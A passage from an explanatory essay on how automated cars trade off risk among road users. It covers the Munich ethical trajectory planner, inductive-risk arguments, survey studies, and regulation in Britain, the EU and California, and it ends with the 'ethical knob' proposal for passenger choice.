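In this table, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns. If the car plans to turn right, that inconvenience counts for far more than all four crash risks together (6.5). The chance of hitting a pedestrian would have to rise fiftyfold, to 0.05%, to count as heavily against the move. Whether this balance is sensible or terrible, anyone can see it and argue about it. Goodall considers this transparency one of the method's main advantages over machine learning. The method also always recommends some action. Strict rules can fail here.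 For example, a car that must avoid other vehicles no matter what might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a collision when braking would have made the impact minor.

Adding up harms doesn't show who suffers them, and Goodall gives several examples of the problems this causes. If a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, a car programmed to minimise harm would always hit the one wearing a helmet. A car that kept a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because crashes with them do more damage, might have more of its crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may have lower incomes. Goodall therefore wants designers to answer questions that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed for any decision about risk, including whether those exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had a say, and whether the person deciding gains from their exposure. For example, a pedestrian at a crosswalk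 gets little or no benefit from a passing robotaxi's trip and had no say in its software, while the company that chose how it drives earns money from the ride.

Ethical choices also enter through the method a policy uses to combine its goals. Roff argues that when a system has several objectives, engineers must design a way to settle conflicts between them, and that the mathematics they choose favours some behaviours over others. For instance, a weighted sum allows enough saved time to make up for a small added danger, while a strict ranking that puts safety first never does. A third method improves safety only until it reaches a set minimum, then pursues speed.

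The mix of training data raises a similar problem. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how much of the data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants half, so that the car will do the right thing in a crisis. The other wants none, because training on rare disasters could make the car worse at ordinary driving and lead to more accidents. If the second programmer is right, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should accept a car that occasionally hits the larger of two groups. Designers cannot choose the best behaviour for each situation separately, since training for one changes the car's behaviour in others.

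### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a more general version of this argument long before anyone built an automated car. Richard Rudner set it out in 1953, roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
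4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People would demand stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound.

The same reasoning applies to the braking threshold. A car approaching a crosswalk must act either as if somebody is about to step out or as if nobody is, and how much evidence it needs before braking depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brake unnecessarily.

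Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever must act on it. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for a vet treating a monkey but not for a doctor treating a child, so a single verdict of "safe" could not serve both.

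Jeffrey's reply doesn't work for a driverless car as a whole. The car can't report a 3% chance of a pedestrian and wait for instructions, because it is still moving while it waits, and braking, steering away, carrying on and stopping in the road are all decisions. The reply does work for the perception software, which can pass its probabilities to a planner in which somebody else has set how much weight each kind of error gets. Engineers can then check the probabilities against what actually happened, and other people can argue about the weights. This separation is useful, and the engineering view depends on something like it. It is harder to achieve when a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path, since the network may never produce a probability that outsiders can inspect.

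In 2000, Heather Douglas cast doubt on even a partial escape from value judgements by arguing that researchers risk harmful errors when they choose methods and classify evidence, well before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone preparing data for a driving policy must also decide how to label a blurred figure beside a parked van, and when to discard a faint radar signal as noise. If the software discards the signal, the planner has no probability to use. Testing can expose this sort of bias for common objects, because there is plenty of data about them, but it is much less able to do so for rare ones, such as a person lying in the road.

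### The Munich planner

If designers cannot avoid ethical choices, they could make them deliberately. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first attempts to build principles for sharing risk into a working planner. It presents open-source software that combines five such principles. The software generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and picks the path with the lowest cost-function value.

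The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated it from American crash records as the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For a collision between A and B, with masses m_A and m_B, the change for A is

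Δv_A = closing speed × m_B / (m_A + m_B).

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 95% of the closing speed and the car's by 5%. The planner also uses separate injury estimates for people inside and outside vehicles. The researchers left out age, sex and property damage, and they declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

| Principle | How the planner applies it |
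|---|---|
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rules out a path above a set limit if an acceptable one exists |
| Least total risk | Adds the average risk across all road users to the path's cost |
| Equal treatment | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority to the worst off | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability |
| Responsibility | Counts less of the risk to people who helped to create the danger |

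The planner applies the risk limit before comparing paths on comfort and progress. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them on risk alone.

The other four principles become a weighted sum. Let Rᵢ be the risk to person i, and let rᵢ be that person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe it, the cost of a path's risks is

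w_B × average of (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ + w_E × average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + w_M × (largest harm)^γ.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much total risk, equality and the worst possible harm count. The last term doesn't reflect how unlikely the harm is, so an exponent γ of at least 1 shrinks it.

To illustrate the effect of the weights, this invented example gives a car three ways to pass a cyclist while another vehicle approaches. Nobody is at fault, and the worst possible injury is the same on each path, so only total risk and equality matter. These two factors have equal weight, and the risks are in millionths.

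| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Path A has the least total risk, but the cyclist bears most of it. The planner chooses Path B, which seems reasonable. The planner would choose Path A if the designers reduced the weight on equality below 3/16 of the weight on total risk.

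If B is unavailable, the planner ranks C above A, although C makes nobody safer and puts two people in more danger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, since a rule that penalises differences can be satisfied by making the better off worse off. Giving equality a low enough weight avoids the problem in this case, but it also weakens the cyclist's protection.

The responsibility principle is the most contentious. Geisslinger and colleagues include it because people should bear some of the consequences of risks they create, and because pedestrians might otherwise step out in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. The principle also gives drivers of heavy vehicles a little responsibility at all times. But it could have counted against Elaine Herzberg in the Tempe crash, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The researchers acknowledge that a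 car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, and they leave open how much each kind of violation should reduce the weight given to a person's risk.

They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put its own occupants at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put others at much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the collisions that occurred in the simulations, however, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk model.

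The tests weighted every principle equally, as an example rather than a recommendation. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said it planned to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, think the Munich planner still takes the wrong perspective, because it estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. If the car cuts in front of a driver who had it in a blind spot, the manoeuvre may be fully predictable from the car's data but alarming to the driver. This point about uncertainty is stronger than their other criticism, that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision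 would hurt each party. That criticism seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula gives very different results for a pedestrian and a car.

Their own planner can minimise risk in three ways. The egoistic setting minimises the danger to the automated car, as the car estimates it. The altruistic setting minimises the danger to others, using an estimate of how well they can predict the car. The collective setting minimises the average of the two. In all three settings, the planner also tries to make progress towards the car's destination.

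For example, when the automated car needs to turn left across traffic at a T-junction, the egoistic setting makes it turn before another vehicle reaches the junction. On the altruistic and collective settings, it stops and lets that vehicle go first.

Across 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. It slowed the car only slightly, reducing the distance covered at the T-junctions by about 1%. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put the automated car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective setting did.

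Considering other people did not always make the car more cautious. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed and merged behind them when they could not. This suggests that a car's predictability can sometimes justify assertive driving.

The percentages need some caution because they describe the planner's own estimates of risk, not crashes. The researchers set the uncertainty about other road users by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage, and the simulated vehicles did not react to the automated car. The collective setting is also less of an alternative to the Munich principles than its name suggests. By averaging the two sides, it in effect minimises total risk, and the planner could still put most of that risk on one cyclist.

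### Reading the trade from behaviour

Anyone with the code can read the weights in the Munich and collective planners. Most passengers and pedestrians will encounter cars whose code is secret or whose neural networks contain no such weights. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes inferring the implied weights from a car's behaviour. Knox and colleagues did something similar with published reward functions, but Bontempi's method needs only the behaviour.

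Braking is the simplest case. Suppose that making a car slightly more sensitive would catch one more real hazard but cause 500 more needless stops. If the designers set the sensitivity to minimise total harm, they must consider a missed hazard about 500 times as bad as a needless stop. If they thought it was worse than that, they would have made the car more sensitive. Bontempi tested this inference on 20 simulated agents, designed with different ratios for how bad a missed hazard is relative to a needless stop, and could recover the ratios from records of the agents' decisions.

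Speed works in much the same way. Driving faster raises the probability of a crash and lowers the probability of arriving late. A car that has settled on the best speed by its own standards gains nothing from a small change, so the two effects must balance:

w_crash × rise in crash probability = w_late × fall in probability of being late.

Suppose that driving 1 km/h faster would add one crash per 100,000 trips and prevent one late arrival per 100. Keeping the car at its present speed then implies that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as being late. Bontempi simulated ten speed controllers, each with four hours to travel 250 km, and plotted the two effects for each. The fastest controllers greatly increased crash risk for a small reduction in lateness, while the most careful ones sped up only when a tiny increase in risk greatly reduced delay.

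The same driving can imply different values in different places. Bontempi imagines a car trained on quiet desert roads in Arizona and then used, with the same software, in the centre of Naples. If an extra 1 km/h adds one crash per 10,000 trips in Naples and has the same effect on lateness as in Arizona, the implied weight of a crash relative to lateness falls from 1,000 to 100. An owner in Naples who is happy with the car's driving is therefore accepting a much lower value for human life than its designers intended.

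The method's obvious weakness is that it assumes the car's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. A car that drives too fast because of a programming error looks the same as one whose makers care little about crashes. In the simulations, Bontempi also knew the probability of a crash at every speed, whereas an outsider would have to estimate it from accident statistics. To learn how a car divides risk between its passengers and a cyclist, the outsider would also need to separate those two risks, and one equation no longer determines all the weights when there are more than two. The result is therefore better evidence of the trade-off a car's behaviour implies than of the trade-off anyone intended.

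### Whether passengers would accept the risk

A planner that shifts risk from cyclists to the car's passengers may be fair, but people might refuse to ride in the car. Earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers at all costs. Krügel and Uhl tested whether people feel the same about the small risks of everyday traffic.

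In a study conducted in December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of an automated car travelling between two other vehicles and chose its position from left to right, in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it became more likely as the car moved closer to either vehicle. The middle was therefore the safest position for the automated car. The number of people in the other vehicles varied, and some participants had to imagine that they were in the automated car.

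On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when this put themselves in more danger. Each additional person in the fuller vehicle shifted the car they were moving by about two steps when it was empty and about one and a half when the participant was inside, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although that result was weak.

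Participants seem to have understood the picture and realised that they were endangering themselves. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest. The main study had also excluded anyone who failed either of two comprehension questions. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who took part passed both.

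The survey gives some support to shifting risk towards the car's occupants, as the Munich planner is meant to do. It supports only a small shift, since the average movements were small and participants risked nothing by moving a picture on a screen. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose real money whenever "their" car crashes.

### A tool that takes no side

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, doubt that ordinary driving raises the problem. In their view, an automated car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by leaving more room for a cyclist. Moral conflicts arise only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre that sets the passenger's safety against someone else's. They also don't think a car can make moral decisions, since it does not understand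 what its calculations mean. People can still judge the effects of what it does. A coffee machine that served young men but never old women would be discriminating, even though it had no concept of age or sex.

Their alternative, Ethical Valence Theory, is a framework for handling conflicting claims. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more a collision would injure them. A "valence" adjusts the strength of that claim for features the public considers important, such as being a child or a pedestrian. The Munich planner, by contrast, is designed to ignore age. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs the claims when it cannot satisfy them all.

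Evans and colleagues describe several profiles without endorsing any. A "risk-averse altruist" car protects the person with the strongest valence unless doing so would seriously endanger its passenger. In an unavoidable collision, a utilitarian profile minimises the total expected harm, while an egalitarian one also penalises an uneven distribution of that harm. A profile based on John Rawls's philosophy minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that everyone else stays below a danger threshold. This profile must also obey traffic law and may not involve bystanders, so the car can't drive onto the sidewalk to avoid a crash.

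Whether ordinary driving involves conflict depends on what it means to satisfy a person's claim to safety. If it means keeping each person's risk below some acceptable level, a car can usually do that for everyone. But someone has to choose the level, and the car still has to divide up the risk that remains below it. Evans and colleagues seem to concede this. The framework's reward function multiplies the penalty for driving close to someone by a weight based on that person's valence, and they say the weight applies in all driving, not only in emergencies. The car therefore distributes risk whenever it leaves one person more room than another because of their valences.

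Taking no side has advantages. A company could use the same software in places with different expectations, and critics could see how a car's behaviour changes from one profile to another. But a car on the road has to run with some profile and some set of valences. Evans and colleagues admit that programming a moral theory is easier than choosing one and justifying the choice to society. Geisslinger and colleagues endorse a list of principles but leave the weights to a "social consensus" that does not yet exist. Critics can fairly object that neither framework settles the dispute about risk, since people who used to disagree about how close a car should pass a cyclist will now disagree about w_E.

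The new dispute may still be easier than the old one. In the example with the three paths, anyone who gives equality at least a fifth as much weight as total risk will choose B over A, so people can disagree widely about the exact weight and still want the same manoeuvre. Nobody using positive weights would choose C over B. A company can therefore use explicit weights to see which disagreements affect what the car does, but not to decide whose weights to use when they do.

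## The view that law and the public should set the level

Speed limits and drink-driving limits restrict the danger one road user may impose on others, and elected legislators are responsible for them. On this view, the public should also decide the risk tolerance of automated cars. A pedestrian can hardly avoid robotaxis in a city where they operate, has no contract with the company that runs them, and cannot vote out its safety board. Philosophers may reason more carefully about fairness than most people, but that gives them no authority to decide how much danger strangers must accept. The Munich researchers seemed to recognise this when they left the weights in their planner to be set by social consensus.

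Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, base the argument on accountability. Voters can remove the legislators who write traffic rules, so legislators should also be responsible for any more exact definition of good driving that software needs. The developers they spoke to wanted clear guidance and did not want to make these decisions themselves. Under this view, public bodies would set the level of risk and engineers would work out how to meet it.

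### Rules that compare the car with a good driver

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 advisory rules for automated driving. One makes the state responsible for the safety of the automated vehicles it licenses, and another allows licensing only if the vehicles are expected to have a positive risk balance. A third forbids software from choosing between people in an unavoidable accident by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

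Binding international rules followed. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Nolte and colleagues found that neither document defines "risk" or "safety". However, both define "unreasonable" risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Because that level combines the risks to occupants and other road users, it may still permit the transfer of risk to pedestrians that Koopman and Widen object to.

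UN guidelines make the comparison more concrete by modelling how a competent and careful driver would respond when, for example, another car cuts in or the vehicle ahead brakes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that these tests are ethically easy because everybody gains if the car avoids the collision. The tests help much less when making one person safer means delaying another.

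### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has gone further towards a public standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs government authorisation to drive itself, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". To judge safety, the transport secretary must consider a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, these principles are meant to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer than they would be without the cars.

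The standard of a "competent and careful driver" comes from British law on human drivers. Driving below it is careless, and driving far below it can be dangerous driving, a more serious offence. Courts apply the standard to one driver after the event, whereas a minister has to apply it in advance to software that may drive thousands of cars.

The government published a draft statement of ten principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under these principles, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, improve safety for everyone, take particular care around vulnerable road users, respond properly to emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the territory where they operate. The principle on safety for everyone includes avoiding "any disproportionate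 increase in risk to any group of road users".

The level itself was disputed. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The Act allows a standard "equivalent to or higher than" careful and competent driving, and the government chose "equivalent". It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, that a draft UN regulation also used careful and competent driving, and that demanding more would delay cars expected to save lives. Some respondents thought this standard was unambitious for machines that do not get tired or drunk. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against.

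The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain will have too few automated cars in the short to medium term to show whether they meet such a target, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive only after the government had authorised the cars. The same difficulty of measuring rare crashes led the Mobileye researchers to look for a proof.

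According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The full regulatory framework is due by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of parliamentary correspondence (2026).

### The stopped delivery truck

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a delivery truck stopped in its lane, next to a solid double line. One traffic rule forbids crossing the line, and another forbids blocking the road without good reason. A queue is forming behind the car, and the oncoming lane looks empty.

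Here the careful and competent standard rules out pulling out without looking, driving fast past somebody unloading boxes, and waiting indefinitely. It still allows a wide range of behaviour, since one careful driver might wait ten seconds and another two minutes.

A more precise law can remove the conflict between the rules. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A driving policy then needs a definition of "clear". In the table below, the car has to travel 30 m in the oncoming lane to pass a stationary truck. The third and fourth columns show how far away an oncoming vehicle must be when the car pulls out for the two to avoid a collision, with no margin for error. The last column shows the car's stopping distance if someone steps out from in front of the truck, assuming a half-second response and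 braking at 6 m/s².

| Passing speed | Time in oncoming lane | Clear road, oncoming vehicle at 30 mph | Clear road, oncoming vehicle at 40 mph | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.7 s | 120 m | 150 m | 4 m |
| 15 mph | 4.5 s | 90 m | 110 m | 7 m |
| 20 mph | 3.4 s | 75 m | 90 m | 11 m |

Passing quickly reduces the danger from oncoming traffic but increases the danger to a pedestrian hidden by the truck. If the limit is 30 mph, the designers must also decide whether to allow for a driver doing 40. The "careful and competent" standard does not determine either choice, and neither does the Highway Code.

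Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a similar case. An automated car is taking a commuter to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty. Only one expert said the car *should* stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was the only one who specialised in law.

Those who thought the car should overtake said that a car following closely can make a cyclist anxious, that passengers get frustrated, and that slow traffic can create risks and raise emissions. Experts on both sides cited safety, one to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another to avoid disrupting the traffic. An American safety consultant favoured overtaking here but thought automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it.

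The interviews are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how many experts hold each view. The interviewers asked what would happen next, so the experts who said what *should* happen were volunteering an opinion. Several expected the human driver to take control and overtake, which nobody in a driverless taxi can do. The case for crossing is also stronger with a stopped truck than with a cyclist, because a car behind a cyclist is still moving, although a truck hides more of the road.

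### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues looked at responses to a Law Commission consultation, which drew 178 respondents, on whether automated cars should ever speed or drive onto the pavement. Some respondents opposed any speeding because they thought a tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it briefly, such as to finish overtaking before meeting an oncoming car. Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so at low speed to make way for an emergency vehicle. Only about a third would let it do so to keep traffic moving. Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could write enough exceptions to cover cases like these.

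One proposal is an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what society wants from a car's driving and how much each aim matters. An international body would design the common framework. Each country's transport ministry would set the values after consulting the public, and the responsible minister would be accountable for them. A car crossing a border would switch to the local version. Manufacturers could still make some cars sportier or more comfortable than others, as long as each car stayed within the function. Owners could not alter the function.

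Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give the simplest form of such a function:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(Aᵢ(x)).

Here x is a possible outcome and each Aᵢ is an attribute of it, such as physical harm, legality or delay. The function uᵢ converts the amount of that attribute into a score, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The car chooses the outcome with the highest total.

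The delivery truck example can show how this might vary by region. The scores here are invented penalties, so the option with the lowest total is best. Waiting scores 1 for risk of harm, 0 for law-breaking and 4 for delay. Crossing the line scores 2 for risk of harm, 1 for law-breaking and 0 for delay.

| Region | Weight on harm | Weight on law-breaking | Weight on delay | Total for waiting | Total for crossing | Car's choice |
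|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 40 | Wait |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 25 | Cross |

Both regions give physical harm the same weight, but the same car waits in one and crosses the double lines in the other. Region B's legislature has also in effect allowed cars to break its own traffic law when the delay is long enough. Changing the law on double lines would be more honest, although Reed and colleagues would reply that no legislature can foresee every such case.

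Finding out what the public wants is difficult too. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, used a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops to study public views on a self-driving city bus. Participants broadly agreed on several "red lines", including that the vehicles should improve road safety and protect all road users equally. They also agreed that the vehicles should not take risks to save time. Taken literally, that would rule out driving at all, so it cannot be used to decide how much weight to give delay. Workshop participants wanted the vehicles always to obey traffic rules, but survey respondents put avoiding an injury ahead of obeying a rule. The difference may come from the questions, since the survey described a direct choice between the two.

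Gros and colleagues tested a way to find out which attributes people consider relevant. Their 100 participants rated attributes such as physical harm and legality in a series of traffic scenarios, and could add their own. The relevance of four attributes, including those two, differed significantly between life-or-death situations and ordinary driving, so a single fixed set of weights may be too simple. The researchers recruited all the participants on campus, and none was over 34. The ratings therefore cannot represent the values of a whole society, and they leave out the older pedestrians who most need time to cross.

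### Who answers when nobody is driving

A public standard also needs someone to hold responsible for breaking it. Cheddar's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* describes officers in San Bruno who stopped a car but had no driver to ticket. They said their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" and reported the problem to Waymo.

California had already passed a law on this, AB 1777. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, the bill as introduced would have given the offending car fines and points "in the same manner as a human driver". The final version, now section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, instead lets a police officer who sees an apparent violation issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must normally send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice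 creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that critics complained the law did not specify what would happen to a company after a notice. The DMV's regulations partly address this. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue the notices, which the department investigates. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) adds that the department can limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it drives. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

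This arrangement suits software better than a traffic ticket would. A $200 fine means little to a large company, and points on one car's record make no sense when every car in the fleet would have made the same turn. Some conduct will still lead to fines. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a separate law with penalties of up to $10,000 for obstructing emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

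However, a notice depends on an officer seeing a traffic violation. A car that crosses a double line to pass a truck on an empty road could receive one, while a car that regularly passes cyclists with the smallest lawful gap would not. Notices therefore give companies more reason to avoid visible violations than to reduce lawful risks. Strict enforcement would also hold automated cars to a different standard from human drivers. Reed and colleagues note that police overlook or never see many minor violations by people, whereas an automated car constantly records its own speed and position.

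### Vagueness, delay and majorities

One objection is that public standards can be so vague that they leave the decision to developers. Respondents to the British consultations repeatedly asked what "careful and competent" meant. In six workshops held for the government, members of the public moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. If neither the law nor the regulator specifies how much clear road the car needs before it passes the truck, the company will choose the distance, and outsiders may learn of it only after a crash.

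Defenders of this view can reply that testing will give the legal wording more meaning, as it has for human drivers. Britain's driving-test agency has helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering its own benchmark, a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. Such tests narrow the range of acceptable behaviour and leave the judgement with a public examiner. But the company still proposes the settings, and the examiner, who sees only a small sample of a car's driving, can reject only those that look wrong.

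Precise rules can be too rigid. A flat ban on crossing double lines would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down truck. Rules can also take years to write, and a developer can change its driving policy many times in that period. The Law Commissions issued their first consultation paper on automated vehicles in 2018 and their final report in 2022. Parliament passed the Act in 2024, and the complete framework may not arrive until late 2027.

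Reed and colleagues would answer this by keeping the framework fixed and updating the values as evidence comes in from the road. Legislators can also delegate urgent decisions. Under California's new regulations, local emergency officials can order automated cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Such an order works because it is simple. Changing the weight on delay would be slower, since developers would have to test how it affected the rest of the car's driving.

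Even a clear and timely rule could be unjust. In a hypothetical city with 95,000 drivers and 5,000 cyclists, letting automated cars pass cyclists more closely would save each driver a minute a day and seriously injure one more cyclist a year. If everyone voted in their own interest, the closer pass would win easily. Consultation does not solve this if the people most at risk are too few to affect the result or never take part.

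Some evidence suggests that people would be less selfish than that. Participants in the bus study wanted equal protection for all road users, and those in Krügel and Uhl's on-screen experiment accepted slightly more danger to themselves to protect a larger group. Defenders also point out that leaving the decision to companies would hardly help the cyclists, who are not paying for the ride. A democracy can also limit what its majorities may do, as the German commission did when it ruled out choosing between people by age or sex.

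Britain's draft principle against a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group is a limit of this kind. It would apply to the earlier example, in which automated cars halve a city's road deaths but raise pedestrian deaths from three to five a year. The cars would meet the Act's aim of making the roads safer overall, but the transport secretary would still have to decide whether two more pedestrian deaths a year were disproportionate, a word the draft does not define.

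## The view that passengers should choose

On the fourth view, passengers should set their car's risk tolerance, or at least its driving style. Human drivers already choose how they drive within the law. Some stay three seconds behind the car ahead and others one second, and some wait for larger gaps at roundabouts than others would. They don't need official approval for these habits, and supporters of this view think people should keep that freedom when software does the driving.

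Part of the case rests on autonomy. A passenger knows things that manufacturers and regulators don't, such as whether a back injury makes hard braking painful, or whether arriving late means missing a flight. Adults are also allowed to take up motorcycling or mountaineering if they think the pleasure is worth the danger, and it seems odd to deny them a much smaller choice about their own car.

The other part of the argument is about acceptance, since a safe car prevents no crashes if people refuse to use it. Suppose that strictly cautious automated cars crash half as often as human drivers, but only 40% of people will use them. Total crashes then fall to 80% of their former level. If letting passengers choose a driving style raised the cars' crash rate to 60% of the human rate but led 80% of people to use them, the total would fall to 68%. If only 45% used them, however, the total would be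 82%, slightly worse than with the strict cars. The argument depends on how many more people would use a car that let them choose.

### What people say they want

Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. The researchers scored answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). For example, usually driving more than 5 mph over the limit on a highway scored 1. Most people wanted the car to drive like them, but somewhat more cautiously. The average score was 0.482 for their own driving and 0.381 for the car they wanted.

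Those who trusted the technology were an exception, as their two scores did not differ significantly. Some of the demand for caution may therefore come from distrust and fade as people get used to the cars. People's preferences for how the car should drive also varied more than their own driving did, which is a reason to offer a choice. But the participants were volunteers recruited online and by university email, and they answered questions about an imaginary car.

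People may not know their own driving style well enough to ask for it. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues in which participants preferred a car that drove the way they thought they drove over one that drove the way they actually did. The two styles were often different.

Schrum and colleagues built a system that learns a person's driving style from a short drive and can then make it more cautious or more aggressive. They trained it on 30 people in a motion simulator and tested it on another 24. The test participants drove on a divided highway in light traffic, then rode in several automated versions, including one that copied their driving and others that were more cautious or more aggressive. More than 25% preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. Participants who described themselves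 as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy. Schrum and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier work, in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive cars especially strongly.

With only 24 participants, 20% is about five people, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, both studies found that no single style suits everyone and that copying each driver's own style would not solve the problem. Neither measured whether people would use automated cars more if they could choose the style, which the acceptance argument depends on. The ratings also don't show how passengers would want their car to treat pedestrians or cyclists, because the simulated highway had none.

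### The ethical knob

The best-known proposal for passenger choice concerns emergencies. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with three settings. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it gives everyone's life equal importance and minimises the number of deaths. An owner could change the setting before each trip, for example when a child is on board.

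The case for letting passengers choose is partly legal. Suppose a human driver can avoid hitting several pedestrians only by swerving into a wall and dying. In many legal systems, a driver who stays on course can plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape serious danger. A programmer who wrote the same decision into software months earlier was never in danger and might have no such defence. If the passenger makes the choice, the defence may apply again, although the passenger could still have to pay compensation.

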